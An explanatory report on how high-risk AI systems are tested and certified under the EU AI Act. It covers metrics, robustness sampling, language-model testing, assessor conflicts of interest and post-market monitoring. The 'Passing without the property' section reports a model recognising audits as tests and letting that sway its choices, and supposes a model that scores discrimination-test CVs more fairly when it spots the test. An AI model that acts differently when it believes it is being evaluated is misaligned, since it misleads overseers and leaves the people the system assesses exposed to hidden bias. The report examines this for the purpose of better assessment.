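The Commission's request for standards treats "accuracy" in Article 15 as the system's ability to perform its task, not as the percentage of correct answers (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, 2026). The provider chooses the metrics and has to justify them in the technical documentation. The paper identifies four choices in any such evaluation: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and what result is good enough. It argues that each choice involves a judgement about which errors and harms are acceptable.

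One example is an app that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. Suppose 20 people in a population of 10,000 have melanoma. The table compares an app that tells everyone they are healthy with a detector that finds most of the cancers but raises false alarms for 5% of healthy people.

| | App that always answers "healthy" | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found, out of 20 | 0 | 18 |
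| False alarms, out of 9,980 healthy people | 0 | 499 |
| Accuracy (share of all answers that are correct) | 99.8% | 95.0% |
| Recall (share of melanomas found) | 0% | 90% |
| Precision (share of alarms that are correct) | None raised | 3.5% |

The useless app scores higher on accuracy. The other app scores higher on recall, but a developer who cared only about recall could raise an alarm for everyone. Somebody has to decide whether detecting one cancer is worth about 28 false alarms, each of which means anxiety and a visit to a dermatologist. Developers often combine precision and recall into a single F-score, which builds in a judgment about how many false alarms a detected cancer is worth. Outsiders may find it hard to work out that judgment from the score, so Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues see advantages in reporting the metrics separately.

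A test set can have the right proportions of women and of black patients yet include hardly any black women, so the test would not reveal a weakness that affects them. If the data include several photographs of the same patient, the developer should put them all in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise the test partly measures how well the system has memorized patients from the training data.

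The right threshold depends on what the system replaces or supplements. If a hospital uses the detector instead of yearly checks by a dermatologist, the researchers suggest that it should perform better than dermatologists. A weaker detector might be acceptable if it only supplements visits to a general practitioner.

A hiring tool can satisfy one fairness metric and fall short on another. Suppose expert reviewers consider 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women suitable for a job, and the tool shortlists exactly those 70 people. It has made no errors by the reviewers' standard, but the ratio of women's shortlisting rate to men's is 0.75. To raise the ratio to 1, the tool would have to pass over men the reviewers considered suitable or shortlist women they did not. Testing the tool cannot establish which metric is fairer, because that depends partly on whether the reviewers' judgements and the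 applicants' earlier opportunities were fair.

Levy and Perl propose that a public authority, rather than the developer, set the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs over which it applies. Testers would then check whether the system stays within that limit. Levy and Perl compare this to a speed limit, through which society accepts some accidents in return for mobility. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue, in effect, that uniform thresholds cannot work across so many different uses. The two positions are compatible if the authority sets separate limits for narrow uses, such as detectors that replace a dermatologist's check.

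For now, the draft standard on risk management leaves the provider to set the limit. An assessor can at least check that the provider set it before the test, since a provider that sets it afterwards can match the limit to whatever its system achieved.

### Which requirements have tests

Many of the Act's requirements concern things that can't be measured by running the system. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) groups the obligations into 11 requirements and lists 66 methods of verifying them. It labels each method either a test (an empirical evaluation of the system) or a control (a check on documents, processes or safeguards). Counting the entries in its lists gives the following totals.

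| Requirement | Tests | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 0 | 7 |
| Technical robustness and safety | 5 | 2 |
| Privacy and data governance | 1 | 8 |
| Transparency | 2 | 6 |
| Non-discrimination and fairness | 2 | 3 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 1 | 2 |
| Accountability | 0 | 5 |
| Quality management | 0 | 4 |
| Risk management | 1 | 8 |
| Technical documentation | 1 | 4 |
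| Record-keeping | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 13 | 53 |

Only a fifth of the activities are tests, and they concentrate on robustness, fairness and explanations of the system's outputs. Some are less direct than the word "test" suggests. In stress testing, for example, the assessor checks whether someone has exposed the system to extreme loads or unusual cases.

Accuracy gets little direct attention. The only activity under "accuracy and uncertainty" is a review of calibration, which checks, for example, whether a system is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. A well-calibrated system can still be wrong too often. The assessor considers error rates only when reviewing the technical documentation, to check that the provider has compiled evidence of performance.

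Leaving human oversight untested is a choice. Buscemi and colleagues ask the assessor to confirm that a person can supervise the system and take control of it. An assessor could go further and give 40 recruiters a version of the ranking tool that places an obviously strong candidate near the bottom. If only 12 of them noticed, oversight would mostly fail even though the recruiters could override the tool. This experiment costs more than reading a manual, but it measures whether people catch the system's errors, which oversight is meant to ensure.

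Other requirements will always depend on judgement. No experiment can show whether a firm consulted the right people about fundamental rights, or whether a risk it accepted was acceptable. The researchers applied their scheme to an AI system that the truck maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on vehicles. Engineers had tested the system under heavy simulated network traffic and with artificial attacks, but much of the remaining evidence consists of records, responsibilities and plans.

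### Robustness: sampling and proof

A robust system keeps working when its inputs differ somewhat from those expected, for instance when a camera lens is scratched. Testers usually take an input that the system handles correctly, alter it at random within set limits, and count how often the answer changes. If 3,000 altered images of pedestrians all pass, the Rule of 3 gives an upper limit of about one failure in 1,000 for random alterations of that kind. Testers need only the system's outputs, so the method works for a model of any size, and a notified body can use it without seeing the model's parameters.

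Levy and Perl recommend a method called RoMA, which is meant to get more information from each sample. For every altered image, it records the system's confidence in the most likely wrong answer. It then checks whether these values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), transforms them if they do not, and uses the curve to calculate how often confidence in the wrong answer would exceed a chosen threshold. An extended version, gRoMA, repeats this for many images in a category and averages the results.

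Extrapolating from a curve in this way can estimate failures too rare to appear in the sample, if the curve is accurate at its far end. Levy and Perl report a trial with random typing errors, in which the values often did not fit a normal distribution. The estimates were still close, at 94.44% robustness compared with a true 94.61%. An error of 0.17 percentage points is harmless for many purposes, but Levy and Perl also propose the method for an emergency braking system with a limit of one failure in a billion per hour. The error in the trial is more than a million times larger than one in a billion.

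Hoeffding's inequality, the formula they use to bound the remaining uncertainty, has the same difficulty. A margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. Such sampling can support claims about failure rates measured in percent or perhaps tenths of a percent, and the braking example remains an illustration.

Formal verification can cover every input in a defined region, rather than just a sample. A solver either proves that a property holds throughout the region or finds a counterexample. Researchers have applied this method to ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose networks have about 300 neurons each. According to Levy and Perl, exact methods become impractical beyond a few thousand neurons, and they require full access to the model. Faster methods that calculate looser bounds can handle larger networks, but sometimes can't determine whether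 the property holds. Language models with billions of parameters are far too large for exact methods.

Even a complete proof covers only the property and range of inputs that engineers specified. They might prove that no brightness change of up to 2% makes a network overlook a particular pedestrian, but that proof would not cover fog or a pedestrian in a wheelchair. Proofs can also reduce the number of samples testers need. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* calculates that if a proof covers all but a certain share of the expected inputs, testers need only that share of the original samples. A proof covering 99.9% of inputs would cut three billion test runs to three million.

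Random alterations imitate accidents, but an attacker searches for an alteration that will make the system fail. Levy and Perl exclude attacks from their method, so it cannot by itself satisfy Article 15, which also requires cybersecurity. Testers usually assess resistance to attacks through red teaming, in which skilled people or programs try to make the system fail.

Kaur shows that a failed attack is evidence of safety only to the extent that the attack succeeds more often against unsafe systems than against safe ones. If an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, one failed attempt cuts the odds that the system is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. If it succeeds against 90% of both, a failed attempt leaves the odds unchanged. A provider that reports only how many attacks its system resisted omits what an assessor most needs to know, which is how often those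 attacks succeed against unsafe and safe systems.

### What is harder with language models

Suppose the firm rebuilds its ranking tool on a large language model. The old version took a fixed list of fields, such as qualifications and years of experience. The new one reads whatever applicants write, in any language and layout, and recruiters can add their own instructions. Nobody can list the possible inputs or draw a random sample from them in advance.

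Levy and Perl cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5% to 20% after minor wording changes that kept the meaning the same. A firm that tests only one version of each instruction therefore learns little about how the system will respond to the versions recruiters type. It would do better to write many variants, test a random selection, and report how much the results differ.

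A language model's outputs can also vary for the same input, because it usually chooses its words partly at random. The same CV may get 74 points on Monday and 69 on Tuesday, so if the cut-off for an interview is 72, the applicant passes only on Monday. Engineers need to run each CV several times to measure this variation, but they also need to test many different CVs. A thousand runs on ten CVs would show quite precisely how the system treats those ten applicants, but would provide almost no information about how it treats others.

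When the output is free text, someone has to decide what counts as a failure. Firms often use a second model as the judge because people are slow and expensive. If the judge misses one in five unfair summaries, 300 results without a recorded failure support an upper limit of 1.25% on the failure rate instead of 1%, because the 1% limit covers only failures the judge detects. The assessor should therefore ask how often the judge agreed with people on a sample that both had marked.

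Even large tests provide little evidence about rare harms. Kaur considers a model that gives no harmful responses to 520 harmful requests, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, and compares the odds that its harm rate is at a given level rather than half that level before and after the test. If the levels are 1% and 0.5%, the odds of the higher level fall by a factor of nearly 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the odds fall by less than a quarter. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are adequate for frequent harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones, for which assessors need other kinds of evidence.

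Updates by the model's supplier create another problem, because a test result applies only to the version tested. *Conformance as a Distribution* ties each claim to a fixed configuration, which includes the model version, instructions, tools, memory and resource limits, and identifies it by a digital fingerprint. If the supplier replaces the model, the fingerprint changes and the old result no longer counts as evidence about the product on sale. The firm then has to repeat the tests, unless the supplier keeps the tested version available. Automated tests take little effort to repeat, but the firm should add new cases each time so that engineers do not gradually tune the tool to the old ones.

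### Passing without the property

A large and realistic sample does not help if the system behaves differently during the test. In September 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and the pattern of speeds. The software switched the emission controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software. The laboratory measurements were correct, but testing more cars on the same equipment would only have made the wrong conclusion look more certain. Researchers from West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust gases on the road.

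An AI system can pass a test without being reliable, even if nobody intends to cheat. If the test questions are public, they may end up in the training data, and the model then recalls answers it could not have worked out. A medical image classifier may learn to recognise the hospital where most of the cancer images were taken. It will do well on test images from the same hospitals and badly elsewhere. Assessors can guard against both problems by testing with unpublished data from a source the provider has never used.

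Language models can also pick up signs that they are being tested. A blog post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's published analysis of transcripts from an automated audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. The analysis indicated that in 43% of the transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice. This does not establish that the model behaves worse at other times. cheema argues that readers also need to know how much, and in which direction, the suspicion changes the model's behaviour.

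A capable model may recognise two CVs that are identical except for the name as a test for discrimination, and score them more fairly than it otherwise would. To measure this in the ranking tool, an assessor could run the same pairs twice, first with the two CVs together and then with them submitted days apart among hundreds of ordinary applications. If the gap in scores is larger in the second run, the first run understates the bias that applicants will face.

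## Whether assessors report what they find

A good test protects people only if the assessor acts on a bad result. Suppose providers submit 100 systems to an outside assessor, and 20 of them are unsafe. The assessor catches 70% of the unsafe systems and wrongly rejects 5% of the safe ones, so it stops 14 unsafe systems and 4 safe ones. Of the 82 that pass, 6 are unsafe, or about 7%.

Now suppose the assessor runs the same tests but, to keep its customers, reports only enough to stop 20% of the unsafe systems. Sixteen unsafe systems then pass along with the same 76 safe ones, so the unsafe share of passing systems rises to about 17%.

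These figures are invented, since nobody has measured either rate for AI, but they illustrate how much depends on reporting. Without any assessment, 20% of the systems on sale would be unsafe, so the reluctant assessor achieves very little, although its certificates look the same as the honest assessor's. Better tests would not help, because an assessor that detected all 20 unsafe systems but reported only four would leave 17% of the systems on sale unsafe.

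Leniency may also lead providers to submit more unsafe systems, because they learn that almost everything passes. If 30 of the next 100 systems are unsafe instead of 20, about 27% of the systems that pass will be unsafe.

### Who chooses and pays the assessor

Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a provider that needs a notified body may choose any notified body. The provider normally pays the body's fee. A body that refuses a certificate risks losing the work of later audits, the renewal and the assessment of the provider's next product. If it is lenient, any harm comes later and falls mostly on other people.

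An assessor can give in to this pressure without lying. It can accept a weak explanation for a bad result, decide that a further test is unnecessary, or treat a failure as a known limitation. Each decision may look defensible on its own. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) notes that scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the providers.

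This commercial tie is weaker in only two cases. Public authorities assess biometric systems for police, immigration and asylum use, and the Commission delegates some assessments under the Digital Omnibus, though the provider still pays for those.

### Independence rules and accreditation

The main rules, on the European Commission's *Article 31* page, require a notified body to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors, and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body, its top managers and its assessment staff may not help design, develop or market high-risk AI systems, or do consultancy work that could compromise their judgement.

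An authority can check compliance with these rules using share registers, employment contracts and invoices. For example, it could discover that an assessor had sold a provider advice on its risk file and then approved the file. It would find nothing wrong with an assessor whose only tie to the provider is the fee, because Article 31 does not restrict who pays. The EU's general template for product laws, Decision No 768/2008/EC, also prohibits tying the pay of managers and assessors to the number of assessments they carry out or to the results. Article 31 requires procedures to safeguard impartiality but does not repeat this rule on pay.

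A body seeking designation applies to its national notifying authority and includes an accreditation certificate "where one exists" (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 29*, a law firm's copy of the provision). Accreditation is therefore optional, but a body without it must give the authority other evidence that it meets Article 31.

Accreditation is a check that an assessing organisation is competent and impartial. Each member state has a single accreditation body, which Jacobs and colleagues describe as a non-profit public authority. An assessor therefore cannot pressure its accreditor by threatening to go to a rival in the same country, as a provider can with notified bodies. The European association of accreditors recommends the standard EN ISO/IEC 17065 for assessments under Annex VII. This standard covers product certification, whereas a related standard, EN ISO/IEC 17021-1, covers only the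 auditing of management systems. An assessor that met only the second standard might be able to judge a firm's procedures but not its AI system.

Jacobs and colleagues think the requirements for assessors suit the Act well, though all four work for Germany's accreditation body. Accreditation can reveal unqualified staff, missing procedures and poor records. It is less likely to reveal that an assessor chose to overlook a bad result, because a file that omits the result may look complete.

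Accreditors have begun to approve organisations to assess AI systems. DEKRA, a German testing company, describes itself as the first laboratory accredited under the Act, and BSI (2026) announced a temporary accreditation on 24 March. Both accreditations came from the Dutch accreditation council and concern biometric systems. The council could examine their staff and methods, but there was no record of mandatory assessments under the Act to examine, because the duties do not apply yet. Designation is a further step, and Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, expected that the procedures might not begin until early 2027.

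Springlex's *Article 45 Information obligations of notified bodies* requires a notified body to tell the notifying authority which certificates it has issued, refused, restricted, suspended or withdrawn. It must also tell the other notified bodies about refusals, so that a provider refused by one body cannot hide the refusal from the next.

The authority could use these reports to look for lenient assessors. Suppose notified bodies refuse 10% of applications on average. A body with average standards and average applicants would still approve 20 applications in a row about 12% of the time, so 20 straight approvals are only weak evidence of leniency. It would approve 60 in a row only about 0.2% of the time, so a run that long would justify a closer look. But few bodies will assess 60 AI systems soon, and one with no refusals may have turned weak applications away at the outset.

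If the authority has sufficient reason to think a body is failing, it must investigate without delay. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 36*, the authority can then restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, and must have the body suspend or withdraw any certificates the body should not have issued. If the member state does nothing, the Commission can intervene under *Article 37*.

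These powers are strong, but authorities can use them only after someone notices a problem. They may also be hard to use while notified bodies are scarce. An authority that withdraws the designation of one of only two or three competent bodies could leave dozens of providers without an assessor, so it may settle for a warning. After a withdrawal, the body's other certificates generally stay valid for nine months, but only if the authorities see no risk and another body takes over responsibility for the systems.

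Notified bodies must also carry liability insurance unless the state assumes the liability. This insurance ensures that there is money to pay victims who win in court, and an insurer may charge a careless assessor more. Both effects depend on victims finding out that they were harmed and proving that the assessor was at fault.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether payment affects assessors' honesty comes from pollution audits. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report a two-year experiment they ran with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

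Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured emissions in three seasons each year and reported to the regulator. The rules looked strict, requiring audit teams to renew their certification every two years and limiting each team to 15 plants a year. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for inaccurate reports.

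Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably reporting measurements they had never taken.

The researchers randomly assigned 233 of the 473 eligible plants in two regions to a new audit system, and the other 240 kept the old one. The table compares both systems with an outside assessment under the AI Act.

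| | Old system in Gujarat | New system in Gujarat | Notified body under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | The plant | The researchers, at random | Usually the provider |
| Who pays | The plant, at a negotiated price | A common pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year | The provider |
| Repeat measurements | None that affected the auditor | A random 20% of readings, unannounced | No fixed share |
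| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year | None |

Engineering colleges repeated the auditors' measurements at the same places and with the same methods, half of them within ten days of the audit. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Near the end of the study, the researchers also had the colleges repeat measurements at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors, to compare the two groups.

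The old system was unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust from the boilers), but the repeat measurements found that 59% did. Auditors also placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where the repeat measurements found only 19%. An auditor who makes up a reading has good reason to choose one that is legal but not suspiciously low. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

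Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly one reading in twenty. Some false reporting remained, since auditors still reported 39% of plants as just below the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the new system than at one in the old, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest auditors. In Gujarat, at least, different incentives were enough to change what auditors reported, although Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

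### What happened to the pollution

More accurate reports are of limited value if plants keep polluting as before. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions again and found that plants in the new system polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary between plants). Duflo and colleagues put the reduction at 28% in a later research summary.

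This result is less certain than the one on reporting. A few plants in the old system had extremely high readings, and when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the high readings were genuine because the same plants had a history of violations. The reduction was also mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

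The share of pollution readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The reductions from honest audits came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator mostly kept its harshest penalties for them. It ordered or threatened closure, or cut off utilities, in more than 70% of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of those against plants slightly over it. If authorities rarely act on unfavorable reports about AI, honest assessors will achieve much less.

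Duflo and colleagues estimated costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of about $7,300. They describe these numbers as far from definitive.

### Why nobody can credit a single reform

Every plant in the new system received all the reforms, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. The researchers had too few plants to test the reforms separately, and they expected some to fail if used alone. For example, auditors who earned more but faced no checks could simply keep the extra money. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with some repeat measurements.

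Two comparisons suggest that the accuracy bonus and the repeat measurements each had an effect. The pollution that auditors reported in the new system had been falling, but it rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system when the accuracy bonus began. Audit firms that had recently had a repeat measurement also became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that checks could happen there too. Neither comparison was randomised, and something else may have changed at the same time.

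A government that copied only the cheapest part, such as a fixed fee, could not rely on these results. Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015.

### How far the result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors, but they believe the underlying conflict of interest exists in every market for outside audits. The AI Act shares the features they blame, since the audited firm chooses and pays its auditor. Gujarat also had several of the Act's safeguards, including auditor certification that could be revoked. Such rules are evidently not enough when nobody checks the reports.

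False reporting is probably less common in Europe to begin with. Gujarat's auditors charged less than an honest audit cost, whereas notified bodies must have permanent expert staff and insurance, and they answer to more than one authority. With less false reporting to remove, the same reforms would bring a smaller improvement.

Repeat measurements should work well for some AI tests. A plant's emissions vary from day to day, but a second assessor who runs the same version of an AI system on the same data should get nearly the same error rates. If an assessor concealed failures in ten systems, an authority that retested a random 20% of all certified systems would have about an 89% chance of retesting at least one of the ten. The cost could be moderate. If a retest cost €3,000 to €7,500, as the Commission once estimated for verification, retesting one system in five would add an average of €600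 to €1,500 per certified system.

Judgements are harder to check in this way. The researchers who assessed the art installation's emotion recognition software passed it despite its 46% accuracy for people aged 70 or over. A second assessor could confirm the 46% and still disagree about the pass. An accuracy bonus needs a correct answer to compare with, and there is no correct answer to how much risk is acceptable. Common limits would help here too. The researchers in Gujarat could spot invented readings because these clustered below a limit that applied to everyone, and there is no such limit when every provider sets its own criteria.

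Random assignment would also need to be adapted for AI. A pollution assessor can inspect any textile plant, but a body with expertise in speech recognition may be unable to judge a system that analyses faces. Assessors also need time to learn how a provider works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year for complex fields such as financial auditing, and the same would make sense for AI.

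The largest limit is that most Annex III systems, including the tool that ranks job applicants, have no outside assessor to assign, pay differently or recheck. Under internal control, providers assess their own systems, which is the most direct form of the conflict of interest.

### PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received PIP implants. The German company TÜV Rheinland was the notified body that approved PIP's quality system. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, and a court in Marseille convicted the founder, Jean-Claude Mas, in 2013.

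TÜV Rheinland had visited the factory eight times over about ten years. PIP knew when the auditors were coming and hid the unapproved silicone. A German patient who sued TÜV Rheinland argued that the auditors would have discovered the switch if they had looked at delivery notes and invoices.

In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the law of the time to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But they had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. The Court left liability towards patients to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed the patient's claim in 2017, while the Paris court of appeal held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

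Nobody established that TÜV Rheinland knew about the silicone and kept quiet. The case shows that the commercial relationship can also affect reporting less directly, by discouraging an assessor from looking hard enough to find problems. The EU has since required unannounced audits for medical devices. The European Commission's *Annex VII* does not mention unannounced visits in its rules for auditing AI providers. An AI provider with advance notice could show auditors a carefully chosen version of its system, as PIP showed its auditors a tidy factory.

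### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had authorised Boeing employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf, while Boeing continued to pay them. In its final report of September 2020, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA.

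The committee reported that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and described the outcome as catastrophic. Some of the authorised employees knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

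Regulators had practical reasons to delegate. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than the FAA's did, and air safety had improved for decades under such arrangements. The crashes show what can happen when assessors' careers depend on the firm they are checking and the regulator does not follow up.

Internal control under the AI Act gives the provider more freedom than Boeing had. Boeing's representatives got their authority from the FAA and had a duty to it. When an engineer checks her own firm's ranking tool, no regulator reviews her result before the sale. EU whistleblower law protects her if she reports a breach, but she would have to choose to report it, probably against her manager's wishes.

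### Whether reputation keeps assessors honest

Certification companies often reply that leniency would hurt their own business. A certificate is worth paying for only if buyers and authorities trust it, so a company with thousands of clients would risk all of that business by being lenient to please one of them. Repeat business can also help, because an assessor that knows a provider well may notice at once that something has changed.

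In separate research on the Gujarat audit market, Duflo and colleagues found signs that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even under the old system. They also expect reputation to matter more in markets with a few large assessors, and the market for AI assessments may begin that way. A damaged reputation can also put an assessor out of business. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 after the scandal at its client Enron.

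But the prospect of ruin had not prevented Andersen's failures at Enron, and auditors in Gujarat filed false reports on a huge scale even though accurate auditors commanded higher prices. Research on credit ratings points the same way. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. Another study found that, within a single agency, the team monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued them. A few famous firms dominate credit rating, so concentration and a valuable name were not enough to ensure accurate ratings.

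Concern for reputation keeps assessors honest only if outsiders eventually find out who was wrong. A crash or a ruptured implant leads to an investigation, though TÜV Rheinland remained a major certifier after the PIP breast implant scandal. Many failures of high-risk AI would never become public. If a shop's software for inferring customers' emotions misreads older faces, neither the shop nor the customers may notice, and nobody will think less of the notified body that approved it. The provider then has little reason to pay more for a strict assessor.

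Authorities could make reputation a stronger incentive for assessors by retesting certified systems at random and publishing the results for each notified body. Buyers could then compare notified bodies, and an honest assessor could prove that its certificates deserve a higher price. Article 45 does not go this far, because it requires notified bodies to report information about certificates to authorities and other notified bodies, but not to the public.

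## Control after the system is on the market

Even an honest assessment describes a system only as it was when it was examined. A year later, the ranking tool may be processing different applications, running on a different model or be used by employers its designers did not anticipate. The AI Act therefore gives providers some duties that continue after the sale, and public authorities can intervene if a system no longer meets the requirements.

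### Why a pass can lapse

A system can become less accurate without being modified, because the people it assesses change. *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (Montana, Nagin and colleagues, 2023) analysed the criminal histories of children born in different years. Models trained on the older cohorts consistently overestimated how likely the younger cohorts were to be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24. The link between a child's characteristics and the risk of arrest had weakened over time. A police tool with this fault could have passed an accurate test when it went on sale.

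People also adapt to technology. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for freelance work. Employers there placed a high value on applications tailored to the job until language models made them easy to write. A ranking tool trained on the earlier applications would keep rewarding tailoring even though it no longer reveals much about the applicant. Recruiters change their habits too, and one who checks every ranking in the first month may check hardly any after a year without an obvious mistake.

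Updates can change performance suddenly. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou put the same questions to the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's model GPT-4. When asked whether a number was prime, the March version was right in 84% of cases and the June version in 51%, which is about as good as guessing because half of the numbers were prime. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

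The June version of GPT-4 was less likely to follow the instruction to reason step by step, and it added formatting marks to its programs that stopped them from running. The results therefore do not mean that GPT-4 had become less capable in general. An older model, GPT-3.5, became better at the prime number questions over the same period. Both versions of GPT-4 are long obsolete, but any firm that builds on a supplier's model still runs the risk that its product will suddenly fail even though the firm has not changed its own code.

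Deployers may also put a system to a new use. An employer might use the ranking tool to decide which staff to dismiss, although nobody tested it on people who already have the job. Some deployers must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system, and Uuk reports that they must update the assessment if relevant elements change. The Commission is collecting comments on a draft template for the assessment until 15 January 2027. However, the duty mainly covers public bodies, firms that provide public services, and users of credit scoring and certain insurance systems, so it doesn't apply to most private employers.

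### The monitoring plan

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as it is in use, and to check whether the system still meets the essential requirements. The provider must describe how it will do this in a post-market monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation and so must exist before the system is sold.

The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the post-market monitoring plan by February 2026. The Digital Omnibus, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, replaces this with guidance that includes a template, due by 2 September 2027. That deadline is only three months before the duties of providers of Annex III systems begin. A careful provider will probably have to write its plan earlier and revise it when the guidance comes out.

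The firm with the ranking tool will struggle to get some of the necessary data. Employers learn how the people they hire perform but seldom learn more about the applicants whom the tool ranked low, so their records will not show whether the tool has begun to reject good candidates. To detect this, reviewers would have to judge a random sample of all applications without seeing the tool's scores. The firm would need employers to share those applications, which they may be reluctant to do unless the contract requires it.

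The sample must be large enough to detect a change. Suppose the tool misjudged 5% of applicants when it went on sale and now misjudges 8%. If reviewers check 100 applications a month and the firm investigates when they find nine or more errors, it has only about a 41% chance of noticing the change in a given month. With 1,000 applications a month and an alarm at 62 errors, the chance is about 98%. A plan that promises only monthly monitoring could describe either sample, but only the larger one would reliably protect applicants.

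### Serious incidents

Monitoring is meant to catch gradual changes. When a system has caused serious harm, Article 73 requires the provider to report the incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The provider must report it as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. Article 73 also sets final deadlines, normally counted from the day the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident.

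| Incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" affecting people in several member states | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents, including serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. It must investigate the incident and correct the fault, but until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. Companies whose systems come under the AI Office report instead to the Office, which passes the information to the national authority.

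These deadlines suit accidents better than discrimination. If a lift door injures someone, the building's owner knows within minutes. Discrimination against deaf applicants by the ranking tool may also be a serious incident, but it becomes visible only when someone compares many results. A provider that never makes the comparison may never become "aware", in which case the 15 days never start. The reporting duty therefore depends on good monitoring, and a provider that monitors poorly will have fewer incidents to report.

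The number of reports will therefore be a poor measure of safety. A rise in the first years could mean that systems have become more dangerous or that providers have started looking for problems.

### When an updated system counts as a new one

A provider that changes a high-risk system has to decide whether the change is a substantial modification, which would require a new conformity assessment. It can avoid a new assessment by planning the change in advance and describing it in the first assessment. For example, it could state that it will retrain the ranking tool every three months on recent applications, and release a new version only if the error rates for each group stay within set limits. Retraining within those limits would not be a substantial modification. Replacing the language model with one from another supplier probably would be, if the change affected compliance.

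Planned changes are useful because they let a provider repair a system quickly. But a plan that merely allows the provider to retrain the model "when necessary" could cover almost any change. The plan's value depends on how precisely the provider describes the changes, the tests and the limits.

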